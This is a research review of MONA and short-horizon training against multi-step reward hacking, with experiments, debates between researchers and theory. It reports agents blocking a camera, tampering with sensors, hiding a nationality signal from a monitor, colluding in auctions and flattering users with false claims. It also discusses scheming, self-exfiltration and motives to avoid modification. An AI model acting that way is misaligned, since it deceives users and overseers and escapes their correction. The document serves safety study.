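Camera Dropbox, the grid world with the camera, allows longer plans than the two-step language tasks. The agent moves around a 4×4 grid, earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into the hole, and loses 0.01 for every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the agent can score with both boxes only by blocking the camera first.

The researchers built the approval signal from a second reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They calculated the best policy under this reward and used that policy's value in each state as the approval. They then added random noise of various sizes to imitate a less reliable overseer.

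With accurate approval, the one-step agent completed the task without blocking the camera, while agents with longer horizons blocked it from more and more starting positions. Noisy approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance before hacking appeared. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. It also hacked less than it did with very noisy approval, presumably because the noise sometimes gave high scores to positions in which a box blocked the camera.

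The range of safe horizons depends on how long the hack is. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent had to use one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers of real systems to estimate the length of the hack cautiously.

These results came from value iteration. The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. On average across ten runs, ordinary training again led the agent to block the camera, while MONA led to the intended behaviour.

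The researchers also started MONA from a network that always hacked, to test whether MONA looked safe only because it steered exploration away from the hack. The network unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box in about as many steps as a new network needed. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and report that the other two were similar.

This is the best evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, but it depended on approval from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and a real overseer would not have such a policy.

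Another environment gave no clear result. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford the higher price in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to bid up to their limits. The agents under ordinary training experimented with collusion, and some used an opening bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. But they ended up bidding honestly, as the MONA agents did, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training set-up.

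### Approval from a frozen model

An obvious way to improve approval is to test what an action leads to, which Farquhar and colleagues tried with the loan applications. For each summary, an untrained copy of the model made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because this copy never learned, it could not develop a code with the agent.

The hack reappeared anyway when the MONA agent learned to write negative summaries for English applicants, which led the frozen model to reject them. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's scores fell, just as they had under ordinary training.

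In the sensor example, suppose a frozen model takes over after the agent's first action and, if the sensor is altered, makes a false claim with probability p. Tampering then earns approval of 0.9 × 2p = 1.8p, which exceeds the 1 earned by honest work when p is above about 0.56. The agent also gains by leaving the sensor in a state that makes a false claim more likely. It no longer has to finish the hack itself at a later step, because the frozen model will do so.

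### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is often easier than carrying it out, so the agent has more freedom. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it for their main language-model experiments.
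3. The overseer delegates the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market. The risk is that the predictor forecasts a high reward without caring how it comes about. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal, expect a high score and bid up the summary's rating.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and the result sets the approval. This blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent can gain by nudging the overseer into completing one unawares, as it did with the frozen model.
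5. The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary training. If it is imperfect, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. The overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and calculates approval from the rewards it collects. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name and has no safety benefit.

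Making approval depend more on actual outcomes is likely to raise the measured reward, and it leaves more room for hacks. This is a reasoned conjecture that Farquhar and colleagues left to others to test.

An overseer who judges an action by its predicted effects could spend thousands of hours researching them, or ask the agent to explain why the action is a good idea. Explanations help the overseer follow unfamiliar plans, but they also give the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

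### Objections from readers

When Farquhar and colleagues presented the work online, one reader asked how MONA would train an agent that uses a computer for general tasks. The reader suspected that such an agent would learn to impress its judges and get little done. The reply was that an agent of modest ability would probably be inefficient but still useful. For example, if the agent is booking a table at a restaurant and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step and then clicking the booking link.

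The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple mistakes. The method permits this because MONA already allows an agent to gain from controlling the state its action leads to. A single click would be a very small step, so the reply suggested letting the agent take perhaps a hundred such actions before each judgement.

Long tasks are harder to judge because the overseer must keep track of everything that has happened. One proposal in the discussion was to have AI systems debate which of two possible next steps is better, with a human deciding. The human would mark down any step they could not follow, even a correct one, and prefer several smaller steps to the same conclusion. This works only if the debate is harder to manipulate than the final result of a long task.

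Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions. In both language-model experiments, MONA made the agents better at the real task than they were before training. Part of the improvement came from rewards that no overseer supplied, such as whether the program ran. The comparison is also unfair in the coding task, because only the agent was told to program badly.

### Comparison with ratings of single replies

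Many chatbots already learn in a way that resembles MONA. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare or rate single replies. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot trains on the predicted rating of each reply. If one reply counts as one step, the rating serves as approval, and a reply gets no credit for making later replies score better.

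Such training therefore gives a chatbot no incentive to use one reply to make the user easier to please in the next. Like MONA, it still rewards flattery that pleases the user immediately, and an outer loop that selects chatbots by how long users stay can restore the longer-term incentive.

Someone who rates a reply may judge only how pleasant or correct it seems, while MONA's overseer has to predict whether it will help later. This difference may be small in practice, because earlier research cited by Farquhar and colleagues found that people often already consider later effects when they give feedback. MONA can also combine approval with rewards from the environment, such as a reward for passing a test, and can extend the horizon to a few steps.

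In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens after the user takes a chatbot's advice, so that raters stop rewarding advice that merely sounds good. This addresses flattery, which is a single-step hack. But the rating then depends on later events, so the chatbot can gain by influencing those events in ways that raters would misjudge. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, would rather keep ratings free of outcomes and deal with flattery by other means, such as better tools for raters.

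Developers move away from both methods when they train language models on long tasks with one reward at the end, since every step then gets credit for the final result.

### Learning approval from examples

The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that no real overseer could make. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers took the time, state and action as input. One estimated the probability that the episode would end with the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

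| Training | Hacked | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original team's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (original team's data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data the original team released, so they give exact figures for the result of the neural-network experiment but do not independently replicate it.

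In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it failed at the task about 88% of the time. This run had only 1,536 training steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, while the original experiments used about a million steps. Most of Heath's settings were run only once. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole cannot block a camera and push in two, so it may have avoided hacking because it lacked the skill. Heath acknowledges this, and expects that longer training could produce either the intended behaviour or the hack.

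Ordinary training with the same small budget would be a more informative comparison than the original million-step runs. If it also produced no hacking, the experiment would not show whether learned approval prevents hacking.

Heath's design also depends on people being able to recognise hacks, a requirement that MONA was meant to remove. One of the classifiers learns to recognise hacks from training examples in which someone has labelled them. A hack that no one can recognise would be labelled a success, and the learned approval would reward the steps leading to it.

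### Tests on larger models

Farquhar and colleagues published MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists it as a way to address deception by agents that work over many steps. However, nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a larger language model or on a long realistic task.

The original team tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. In the online discussion, Farquhar and colleagues said this had probably become easier, but the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue. When a reader asked why AI companies were not already using the method if it worked, the respondent declined to speculate about companies but noted that MONA usually lowers the measured reward and that serious multi-step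 hacking was still rare at the time.

The evidence on MONA from language models still comes from two tasks, each with two steps, that the researchers designed so that a hack would appear. Both the researchers and their readers wanted to see MONA tried on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to hack. Such a test would show whether an overseer's predictions can guide an agent through dozens of steps, where an early mistake in approval could misdirect the later ones.

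## What a short horizon costs in ability

MONA usually lowers measured reward. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, which the designers don't want, and the rest from useful plans that the overseer did not foresee.

### A useful plan with the same numbers as tampering

Suppose an agent has a pile of invoices to process. If it processes them by hand, it immediately receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. It can instead spend the first step writing a script, which earns a reward of 0, and then process twice as many invoices on the next step, which earns a reward of 2.

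These are the rewards from the tampering example with new labels. Writing the script returns 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 0, so an agent with a one-step horizon learns to work by hand. Discounting and cut-offs depend only on the size and timing of rewards, so neither can discourage tampering without also discouraging the script.

Under MONA, the overseer's approval has to make up the missing 1.8. Suppose the overseer thinks the script has a 50% chance of working. The approval is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 for working by hand, so the agent doesn't learn to write scripts. If the script always works, an agent in ordinary training would learn this after a few attempts. Under MONA, the agent's reward reflects the overseer's underestimate until the overseer revises it.

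Longer plans give the overseer more chances to make a mistake. If an overseer recognises each necessary step 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a ten-step plan gets full approval 60% of the time and a 64-step plan about 4% of the time. The actual loss would be smaller if the agent could reach the same goal by another route.

*From Player to Master* (2026) suggests how a shorter horizon reduces ability when nobody supplies the foresight. It trained models to keep notes for an agent that plays the same game repeatedly, using training runs of either two or five turns. Over ten consecutive games, the models trained on five turns did better, and their lead grew as the games went on.

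Much of the benefit of long-horizon training may come from combining ordinary steps into long sequences. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared successful runs from before and after such training. The original model gave the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but it was extremely unlikely to produce the whole sequence. If this is typical, an overseer would have to pick the best of several plausible actions dozens of times in a row, but would seldom have to recognise an exceptionally clever one.

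### Move 37

Experts sometimes fail to recognize a good move when they see it. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards how good it was. An overseer rating each move in advance would have given it a low rating, and training on such ratings would have made moves like it rarer. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like this would be difficult, if not impossible, to get from MONA. An agent trained on experts' forecasts may outplay those experts, but it still has no reason to learn a move that leads to a position they undervalue.

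Go is also the best case for ordinary training, because the rules define winning exactly, so a strategy that reliably wins is good even if it baffles people. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high return could be brilliant, or it could have led the agent into an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer measures what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, so whether it helps or hurts overall depends on how valuable the good ones are, how harmful the bad ones are, and how likely training is to find each.

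### Ngo's objection and Shah's defence

This dispute is older than MONA. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against short-horizon training in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper, defended short-horizon training in the comments.

Ngo mainly argues that judging results is easier than predicting them. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under short-horizon training, the supervisor must decide at once whether it was good. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can score the email 0, wait for the reply and score that, and training will credit the email for the result. Similarly, one can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts. A simple program can tell who has won a game of Go, but Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if someone had first had to understand the merits of each move. The supervisor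 of a short-horizon agent would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more so.

Ngo concedes that any method must rely on predictions for feedback on very long plans, because nobody can wait decades to score them. Ngo would also think better of short horizons if credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck. Some evidence suggests it is, such as GRPO's difficulty with long tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents on runs of more than 75 tool calls, found that simply extending a conventional method wasted many expensive runs early on and could stall later. However, its researchers overcame these problems partly by lengthening the horizon gradually, so the bottleneck has not stopped long-horizon training.

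Shah defends approval on safety grounds, because a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. Ngo challenges this with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the reward is the number of berries, the agent can gain by first acquiring resources and power. If a supervisor instead approves each action according to how many berries they expect it to lead to, and those expectations are accurate, the approval also favours acquiring power. Ngo accepts that most approval functions might be safe, but sees no advantage in this if none of the safe ones produces the behaviour people want.

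Shah replied that a supervisor who saw an agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove. Ngo pointed out that a supervisor who notices this could equally penalise it through the reward. Shah largely agreed, but thought people are better at giving approval than at designing rewards. For example, nobody would have approved of the boat in CoastRunners going in circles.

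Ngo also showed that any approval function M has an equivalent reward function, for which ordinary training has the same best policy:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. In the invoice example, accurate approval gives 1 for working by hand, 1.8 for writing the script and 2 for using it. The formula turns these into rewards of 1, 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and 2, which are the original rewards. A short horizon therefore doesn't make the best policy any safer by itself. What matters is how people arrive at the numbers. Shah saw no reason to make the conversion, since approval has already solved the credit assignment problem and the equivalent reward would make the agent solve it again.

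The equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with the feedback, which is the case MONA is meant for. Ngo doubts that short horizons help much even here. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book will contain propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the story is going. If they predict the propaganda in enough detail to be swayed by it, they will give the opening too much approval. If they can't predict in that much detail, they also can't supervise useful work that depends on details, such as making the particular bolts that a rocket will need months later. Ngo allows that manipulation might require more precise predictions than useful work does, but thinks this is unlikely.

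Shah said the main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences, and Ngo broadly agreed with that description. Shah thinks they can, because people mostly act on habits and rules they have learned. Ngo expects the most valuable agents to find new strategies, for which old habits are a poor guide.

The two positions rest on different premises:

- **Ngo's objection** requires that people can judge outcomes reliably and that training can trace them back to the right actions. It loses force if the agent can make a bad outcome look good.
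- **Shah's defence** requires an overseer who is abler than the agent, and errors in approval that don't add up to a harmful plan. Shah hopes to get such an overseer by giving people AI assistance, such as debates between AI systems.

Shah conceded that short-horizon training would have little or no advantage if people wanted an agent more capable than its overseer. In the MONA experiments with language models, the overseer was only a copy of the model the agent started from, but those tasks had just two steps.

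### What an agent has to know about its world

An agent that can achieve many long-term goals must know a good deal about how its surroundings work, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove. By a world model they mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal has depth n if it consists of n subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any n above 1, one can then recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

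|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. At a depth of 2, the error bound is 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The bound falls to 0.11 at a depth of 50 and 0.03 at 500. The method offers the agent a choice of two goals and observes which one it pursues. That choice indicates which goal is more achievable, and a series of these choices narrows down P. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

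A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be reached on the next step. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need to have learned them.

Short-horizon training does not necessarily keep agents ignorant of how their environment works. The first theorem depends on what an agent can do, however it was trained. If far-sighted approval made a MONA agent good at a wide range of long-term goals, that agent would contain a world model too. An agent trained only on immediate rewards might not have one, though a language model may already have learned much of one from text. The proof covers only fully observable environments, and it does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

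Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to help supervisors who know less than the agents do. This could help them predict the effects of unfamiliar steps, but no version of the method yet works at the scale of real systems.

### When looking less far ahead improves results

A short horizon can also make an agent perform better. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied agents that estimate from data how their environment works and then compute the best policy for that estimate. With little data the estimate contains errors, and an agent that plans far ahead can overfit, choosing a policy that does well in the estimate only because of those errors.

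They show that, for a given reward function, the discount factor γ controls how many policies would be optimal in at least one possible environment. At γ = 0 there is normally only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as γ rises, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more of these policies there are, the more easily noise in the data can make a bad one look best.

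Let γ_eval be the discount factor that designers use to judge the agent, and γ the one it plans with. With probability at least 1 − η, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

(γ_eval − γ)·R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2·R_max / (1 − γ)²)·√( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / η) / 2n )

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of samples of each action in each state. The first term bounds the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks to 0 as γ approaches γ_eval. The second bounds the loss from an inaccurate model, and it rises with γ and falls with more data. The horizon that minimises the bound therefore gets longer as data accumulate. The bound is too loose to be used to choose a horizon, though. With γ_eval = 0.99, no policy can return more than 100 times R_max, and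 at γ = 0.9 the first term alone is 90 times R_max.

In simulations of 1,000 random environments judged at γ_eval = 0.99, the best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the amount of data. *HaM-World* (2026) found the same pattern when it varied how far ahead an agent planned with a learned model in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in every task. At 20 steps, three of the four results were 9% to 86% worse than at the original setting.

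In the long run, this benefit does little to make up for the ability an agent loses under MONA. It fades as the agent's model of the world improves, and a better model is also likely to help the agent find reward hacks that take many steps. Farquhar and colleagues add that reward hacking is distinct from poor generalisation, since an agent that generalises perfectly can still exploit a faulty reward.

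### Ratings that reward flattery

Training on immediate ratings can also harm users. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise developers for training chatbots on what users like at the time. By "myopia" they mean the rater's short-term view, not a short optimisation horizon. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first but gradually eroded expertise. They also cite research suggesting that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair relationships after a conflict. Their paper reviews other research and doesn't test a new training method. They also point out that training is only one cause of these harms, and a specialist could lose skills by relying on a chatbot whose answers were all correct.

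Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the effect of immediate ratings with a chatbot that advised simulated customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see all the specifications, but customers had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature got −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available.

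Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from a larger language model that played the customer. When the model rated each conversation immediately, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while the customers' true utility fell below 0. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. When the researchers instead simulated the purchase and its result before asking for the rating, ratings and utility rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions was 8K. In an online study, people also did better with the chatbot trained on these later ratings and were more satisfied.

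Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulator predicts what the product is like without using the conversation. The chatbot therefore can't gain by misleading the simulator about the product. But it can still gain by influencing what the simulated customer does, much as the loan agent gained by influencing the frozen model. Even a long simulation ends, so a chatbot could also learn to recommend products whose faults appear after that point.

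Rating shopping advice in hindsight seems worth the risk, because the result is clear soon after the purchase and a chatbot can do little harm by influencing which television someone buys. An agent that runs a long project has many more ways to influence what its overseer later sees, so giving the overseer better information beforehand would be safer. A rater who could see the television's specifications would have caught the false claim without any simulation.

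Longer-term ratings also raise the question of who decides what is good for the user. Denton and colleagues note that retention, a common long-term measure in recommender systems, may reward addiction. What people want now can conflict with what is good for them later, and cultures differ on what a good life is. Researchers also find it hard to trace a change in someone's well-being to a particular chatbot behaviour, so scores for such changes would be noisy as well as contested.

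### Does valuable work need long-horizon training?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith thinks that much of the research needed to make AI safe could come from systems trained on short tasks. These systems could look for bugs, run brief experiments, test security and draft papers while people and other AI systems check the work.

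Short-horizon systems might also help with long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. An AI system suggests a plan and then one step at a time, optimizing only for the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good next step, the system earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the billion dollars. If the person is easily fooled, the system will suggest steps that look good but don't work. Carlsmith considers that failure less dangerous than a plan designed to take power.

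The example assumes that people can check a plan they couldn't have thought of, and that the system can't seize control of its own reward. The first assumption failed for Move 37, which top players misjudged even after seeing it. Carlsmith acknowledges that some important tasks may be impossible to check, that training might not produce a system with only short-term goals, and that someone could easily turn such a system into one that pursues long-term goals. Developers may also train on long horizons because it works better.

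By 2026 developers were training agents on long tasks. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. One founder called long-horizon tasks the future direction, and the interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba for training agents on software projects that can last hours, with hundreds of interactions and nearly a million tokens per attempt. The score for the finished or partly finished work determines the credit for every part of the attempt that is used in training. After 48 training steps, the company's flagship model, Qwen 3.8, improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building whole code repositories. The researchers didn't compare this with short-horizon training, so the result doesn't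 show that the long horizon was necessary.

Training with a long horizon also takes less supervision. According to Barber and Denain, several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Scoring 64 attempts by their outcomes takes 64 automatic checks. If each attempt has 64 steps, an overseer who approves every step must make 4,096 judgements. AI overseers could do this, but the designers would have to pay for them and trust their foresight.

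### When the trade is worth making

Suppose a short horizon loses a reward of c per task. Long-horizon training avoids this loss, but with probability p per task the agent carries out a harmful plan that nobody detects, at a cost of H. The short horizon is worth its cost when

pH > c

In the invoice example c is 0.8, so if p were 1 in 10,000, the harm would have to be more than 8,000 times the reward for processing the invoices by hand. In most office work, the harm would not be that large. But designers can't estimate p from their monitoring records, because undetected plans don't appear there.

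A long horizon is better when a program can verify success exactly, as in Go, and the agent can't interfere with the program. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most useful where people judge success imperfectly and don't trust themselves to evaluate the agent's steps. They would also consider it for present systems in special cases where even rare, disguised violations of a rule are unacceptable and the monitor may miss them. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A lender that must never use nationality is one such case, because ordinary training taught the loan agent to convey nationality without its monitor detecting it.

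Designers can also mix the two approaches, for instance by using a horizon of a few steps, as in Camera Dropbox. Ngo favours adding some short-horizon supervision to training that otherwise uses a long horizon.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* proposes scientific research as a test of the tradeoff between safety and ability. An agent rewarded for statistically significant results can get more reward by trying many analyses and reporting the one that works. An overseer could instead approve the study's design before any data are collected, as journals do with pre-registered studies. The agent would then gain nothing by searching for a significant result, but it would also get no reward for following up an unexpected pattern in the data.

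## Whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents

The theorem about MONA's control incentives concerns what training rewards, but a trained agent may have other goals. Ngo and Shah disagreed about the merits of short-horizon training, but both accepted this point. Shah added that such training isn't particularly likely to produce short-sighted thinking in generally intelligent systems. Farquhar and colleagues write that their method, MONA, "just removes the incentive from RL" for multi-step hacks. They warn that a model that developers have given its own character may pursue hacks that its training does not directly encourage.

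Ngo's reason is that accurate approval rewards the same reasoning as ordinary training. In the invoice example, both methods can teach an agent to write the script. An agent trained by either method has to work out whether a script would help later when it meets an unfamiliar task, so both methods strengthen the habit of thinking ahead.

An agent can think ahead without caring about the outcomes it predicts. A chess commentator, for example, can work out a player's best plan without wanting that player to win. Training with a short horizon could therefore produce a harmless forecaster, but it could also produce an agent with long-term plans of its own.

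### Imitating people who plan

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and people plan ahead. Suppose someone writes friendly emails for a month before asking for a favour. A model that predicts this person well will write the same friendly emails, even though its training scored each word separately.

Demski argued that training a network to copy a Q-learning agent one step at a time gives much the same result as Q-learning itself. If the original agent, with γ = 0.9, tampers with the sensor, an accurate copy will tamper too, even though it was trained with a one-step horizon.

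Hubinger replied that an imitator still differs from an agent that pursues reward, because the imitator also reproduces the original's odd habits, which the reward-pursuing agent would drop. The risk then depends on whom the imitator copies, and an accurate copy of a trustworthy person would plan no more dangerously than that person. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that an imitator with a truly short-sighted goal would never give someone a simple plan just to make that person's later actions easier to imitate.

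This defence works only if the imitation is accurate. In one example from the same post, an imitator sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into paperclips. Demski also considered a system that answers hard questions by combining many imitated answers. Demski suggested that independent errors in single answers might do little harm, but a mistaken idea of what people value could distort every answer that relies on it.

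### Goals that outlast the training horizon

Training can also produce a goal that extends beyond the period it scores. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins over those ten minutes or over all time. Both goals earn the same score as long as they lead to the same actions. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, even though some people care about such effects.

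Suppose the model has 20 coins and could spend 5 of them on a mine that starts to pay after the ten minutes are up. A model that wants coins for all time might buy the mine and score 15 instead of 20, and training would weaken that tendency. But this happens only if such offers come up in training and the model accepts them. If the model understands its situation, it might decline, because a high score keeps it in use and lets it collect more coins later. In a 2026 post on reward-seeking, OpenAI makes the same distinction between a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The two models could behave identically in training.

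*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some reason to expect the simpler motive of scoring well for its own sake. Scoring well as a means to a distant goal takes an extra step of reasoning that training never needs, and that step might disappear. But Carlsmith notes that a goal without a time limit might be simpler to represent, which could free some of the model's capacity for collecting coins.

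MONA makes the question harder, because its overseer approves actions based on their expected future effects. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers want a model to maximise their company's long-term profit, so they reward each action that seems likely to serve it. The model could learn to seek the reward itself. But if the overseers judge well enough, a policy that aims at long-term profit may get the highest reward. The two policies get different rewards only where the overseer is wrong. In the invoice example, an overseer who underestimates the script gives it less approval than working by hand. An agent that wants to process as many invoices as possible writes the script anyway, so it gets less reward than an agent that wants approval.

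According to Redwood Research, MONA favours agents that care only about the score of the current action over agents that care about the whole episode, but it need not produce either. It could produce a mix of drives that happens to score well. An agent that cared only about the score of its current action would be valuable, because a single action gives it almost no chance of seizing power. Such an agent need not be less useful, because developers could switch off the approval after training and tell it that each action is now scored by the task's final reward. The agent would then do best on each action by working towards that reward.

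An agent that starts out short-sighted may not stay that way. A long-term goal gives an agent reason to preserve that goal in its later thinking, but a goal such as "maximise current reward" gives it little. Redwood Research therefore expects that small long-term motives could come to dominate once an agent reflects on what it wants. Another of its posts, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), adds that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, by chance or from an especially ambitious task, because it could then spread between running copies of the model through shared memory or continued training.

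### Byrnes and Shah on short episodes

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that nearly all current kinds of reward would eventually produce AI that schemes. He reasoned that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so a capable agent learns to want to break rules undetected. It might then copy itself out of the laboratory if it could do so without getting caught. The copy could gather money and computing power to help the original pursue almost any goal.

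Shah objected that rewards depend on what happens within some limited time, T, after an action. If training scores an action by its results over the next hour, stealing computing power raises the score only if it improves results within that hour. Shah thought T was still too small for such schemes to raise the reward.

Byrnes's post had also raised a secondary worry that a system designed to have only short-term desires might acquire long-term ones by accident. Shah agreed, and said this was a reason to want MONA even though T was already limited. But if that was the main argument, Shah said, the conclusion should be that scheming might happen, not that the approach was doomed. Byrnes accepted this and edited the post to give the worry less weight. Byrnes's main reply was that, for future AI that learns and plans as the brain does, he did not think any T would link the length of its plans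 to its training. He gave the example of his ten-year-old child, who has a 30-year career plan, three times as long as the child has been alive.

Byrnes was mainly concerned with AI that, like the child's brain, weighs imagined futures directly. Byrnes made weaker claims about language models, and thought their MONA-like training was helping to limit the damage. People rate a chatbot's replies within a conversation, and models usually train on checkable problems in a closed environment. Shah's argument therefore applies better to language models than to the systems that most concerned Byrnes, but only while T stays small. Another reader expected valuable tasks to raise T to a year or even ten. Alibaba's training tasks, which can last hours, are far shorter than that but already much longer than a single reply.

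### Cooperation between successive selves

An agent that cares only about its current reward may still act in ways that benefit later agents. For example, one agent left alone the button that adds 1 to the current reward and takes 10 from the next episode's, because it assumed that its earlier self had reasoned the same way.

An agent's uncertainty about its own position can have a similar effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players choose at the same time and each cares only about the current round. The game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions before assigning payoffs. The table gives one player's payoffs.

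| Player's choice | Other cooperates, no swapping | Other defects, no swapping | Other cooperates, 50% swapping | Other defects, 50% swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Swapping makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, which it never is otherwise, because a player who defects may end up defecting against themselves. With these payoffs, any chance of a swap above one in three is enough. An agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use faces a similar uncertainty. If it would gain much more by misbehaving in use, it may behave well for now in case it is still in training.

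In a stranger case, an agent chooses between two buttons. The first gives it a reward of 1 and ends the run. The second reduces its reward by 1 and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. A short-sighted agent should press the first. But it may suspect that it is only a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, and it might then press the second to improve its chances of existing.

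The best reply is that training usually works against such cooperation. A reader of the post argued that policy-gradient training rewards agents for defecting if they meet such situations in training. Carlsmith describes a game similar to the dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used. Each day, an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Taking always raises that day's reward, so training reinforces it.

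Carlsmith was not fully convinced, because an agent on a lucky day gets far more reward than it expected, which might reinforce whatever it did. If a fraction c of the days on which agents give are lucky, and a fraction d of the days on which they take, giving earns 10c on average and taking earns 10d + 1. Giving therefore earns more only if c exceeds d by more than 0.1. Krueger and colleagues found this kind of correlation with past behaviour in some of their short-sighted learners, so designers can't rule it out without looking at the details of the training.

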